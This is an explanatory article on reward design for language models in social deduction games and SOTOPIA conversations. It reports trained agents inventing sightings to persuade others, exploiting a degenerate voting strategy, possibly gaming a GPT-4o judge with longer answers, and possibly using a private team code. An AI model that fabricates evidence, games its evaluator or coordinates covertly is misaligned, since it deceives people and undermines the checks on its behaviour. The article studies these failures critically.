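The rewards for reading and influence avoid the main weakness of a material count in Chess. The program assigned the roles, so it can check whether a suspicion is correct, and it can count votes exactly. Zhang and colleagues could therefore reward explicit events closely tied to winning, much like the key in the locked-door task, instead of estimating who was winning. Strategist's Avalon player, by contrast, relied on advice that a language model had written and revised.

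Even in these games, the value of an explicit event can depend on context. In Avalon, Merlin could earn a high influence reward by steering every vote against evil players, but this might reveal Merlin's identity to the Assassin and lose the game. The reward for accurate beliefs doesn't have this problem as long as the beliefs stay private. In Werewolf, persuading the village to vote out a wolf is nearly always useful, which may be one reason the method worked so well there.

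### Listening and speaking in *Among Us*

In an earlier experiment, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of result, prediction and reward more cleanly. Their paper, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the game *Among Us*, in which crewmates carry out tasks in a set of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to play the crewmates. The basic reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a reward for completing tasks.

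They added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening signal trained the model to give the true imposter a higher probability, by reducing the loss

−log π(q | τ)

where q is a vote for the imposter and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. Like KataGo's prediction of who will own each point, this is a target to learn and doesn't reward any action.

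The speaking signal was a reward. If B is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give the true imposter, the player who has just spoken receives

B_after − B_before

Suppose three crewmates suspect the imposter with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4, and these rise to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after a message. Their sum, B, rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns a reward of 0.6. This reward has the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, with B as the potential. But only the speaker receives each change in B, and the program doesn't subtract the accumulated changes at the end, so the guarantee of policy invariance doesn't apply.

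Crewmates trained with both signals won about twice as often as those trained on the basic reward alone. Sarkar and colleagues found that most of this gain came from listening, which meant learning to predict who the imposter was. The speaking reward, given for making others believe the truth, added relatively little. Models trained to listen already tended to share their suspicions. Models trained on the basic reward alone voted for everyone with equal probability, even when they started from a version that could identify imposters.

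Even against imposters trained to beat them, the fully trained crewmates won between 51 and 56 percent of games. But the speaking reward has a serious flaw, because crewmates earn it by convincing others of the truth whether or not their evidence is real. They sometimes invented sightings to get the actual imposter ejected.

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the players together, the crewmates found an even stranger strategy. They stopped talking and voted out the only player who still spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first but would have failed as soon as the imposter learned to keep quiet. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's weights frozen, so that the others had to cooperate with a player who didn't share their habits.

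Zhang and colleagues describe no such safeguard in their team training. Their tests against nine other models changed only the wolves, so a team with a private code might beat them all. Ratings of complete games count somewhat against a private code as the explanation. Blinded evaluators gave the trained nine-player Werewolf team 2.52 out of 5 overall and the untrained one 1.43. The gain in ratings of how humanlike the play was was smaller and statistically unclear. The paper describes the evaluators as people, but one of its checks leaves out games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that model overlapped with the evaluator, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

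### Rewards for free conversation

SOTOPIA is a role-playing environment for social conversations in which each character has a private goal. Each character gets seven scores, which cover the goal, the relationship, money, believability, knowledge, keeping secrets and following social rules. In one example, Donovan's goal is to persuade Noah to watch a comedy, and Noah agrees after Donovan offers to buy a boba tea. An annotator gave Donovan 9 out of 10 for the goal, 3 on a scale from −5 to 5 for the relationship, and −1 for money because of the tea. In training, a language model usually gives these scores.

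For Sotopia-RL, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read a finished conversation and judge how much each utterance had contributed to the outcome. The reward for the utterance at turn t is

r_t = G × A_t

where G is the score for the whole conversation and A_t is a number from 0 to 1. If a conversation scores 9, a decisive offer might earn all 9 points and a polite aside only 3. Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained another model to predict the result from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions to reward a model with 7 billion parameters.

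The table compares several ways of dividing the credit in 14 difficult scenarios. GPT-4o scored how well the goals were met, and a model trained only by imitation always played the other character.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, only imitation of GPT-4o | 6.76 |
| The conversation's full goal score | 5.61 |
| The full goal score for one chosen utterance, 0 for the rest | 6.64 |
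| Shares of the goal score that add up to the whole | 6.74 |
| A separately judged fraction of the goal score | 7.21 |
| The same method, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the full score was worse than no reinforcement learning. This differs slightly from ordinary outcome-only training, because the separate reward model had to predict that score for each utterance, but the comparison still suggests that judging utterances individually can help. Hindsight was also important, as the final goal score was only 6.69 when GPT-4o had to judge each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation. A Chess program also has to evaluate positions without this kind of hindsight, but a strong one can search ahead.

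*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces GPT-4o's direct division of credit with a calculation from game theory. The program removes some of an agent's utterances, along with the replies to them, and simulates how the conversation might continue. GPT-4o scores the results. An utterance's credit, called its Shapley value, is the average amount it adds to the score when the program puts the utterances back in every possible order.

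Suppose a conversation has two utterances, a friendly opening and an offer. The expected score is 4 with neither, 5 with the opening alone, 4 with the offer alone and 8 with both. Restoring the opening adds 1 point if it is restored before the offer and 4 if it is restored after, so its credit is the average, 2.5. Restoring the offer adds 0 or 3 points, so its credit is 1.5. The two credits add up to the full gain of 4 points. The opening gets credit for making the offer work, a contribution that a judge looking only for direct progress toward the goal might miss.

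The number of possible subsets doubles with each utterance, so the program samples up to 200 of them and simulates two continuations for each, which means up to 400 simulations per conversation. With GPT-4o as the other character, Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 on the difficult scenarios and list Sotopia-RL at 6.68. Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, which would reduce the improvement to 0.01. The Shapley value divides a total fairly, but it can't correct errors in GPT-4o's scores, and a conversation with remarks removed from the middle may be harder to judge.

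Other recent methods differ mainly in when the judge gives its scores. *SocialRL* (2026) scores every turn against written criteria and changes their weights as the conversation moves through its stages. Its agents did better than the other noncommercial methods in the comparison. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses GPT-5 to score the finished conversation, and the learning algorithm divides the credit. The reward comes only at the end, as in Chess, but it is still an estimate.

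### Checking and gaming the judge

Researchers usually check such a judge by comparing it with people and with other language models. Yu and colleagues had four people score individual utterances in 20 conversations. The correlations between GPT-4o's scores and theirs ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 among the people. Different language models also tended to agree on how much each utterance had contributed, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

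A judge whose scores agree with people's on ordinary conversations may still misjudge those of an agent trained to raise its scores. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested the trained agent with five judges and five conversation partners. It scored higher than the imitation model in every case, though when GPT-4o was the judge, the gain ranged from 0.17 points with one partner to 1.48 with another. They conclude that the agent hadn't learned to exploit the judge.

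Their test with people only partly supports this. For each training method, annotators scored how well the goals were achieved in 28 conversations, without knowing which method had produced them. When Yu and colleagues replaced an earlier method with individual rewards for the goal alone, GPT-4o's average score rose by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. When they added the rewards for the relationship and knowledge, GPT-4o's score rose by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. The added rewards may therefore have mostly taught the agent to raise GPT-4o's scores, although 28 conversations are too few to be sure.

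Other measurements also give reason for caution. Across all 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the combined reward, on a scale where 0 means the agent revealed nothing. The reward for knowledge may have encouraged the agent to share too much. The average utterance also grew from 37 to 77 words. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of richer conversation, but a judge that favors long answers would produce the same change. Small changes to the reward also lowered the goal score on the difficult scenarios. Doubling the weight of any one of the three parts reduced it from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a reward for believability reduced it to 6.30.

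Potential-based shaping wouldn't solve this problem because it would preserve the policies that get the highest final score from the judge, including any that do so by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In Werewolf, researchers can ignore the intermediate rewards in the final test and count wins, but the final test in SOTOPIA is another judgment, so they need people to check it, even though people also disagree.

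He et al. train models on games that have a winner, which avoids using a judge as a reward, and hope the skills will carry over. They tested their models in 17 social games, most of which weren't part of the training. Overall ratings rose by 39 to 80 Elo points, depending on model size. The gains came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three models, from bargaining. Ratings didn't change significantly in bluffing games, games of social strategy or simple games with fixed payoffs.
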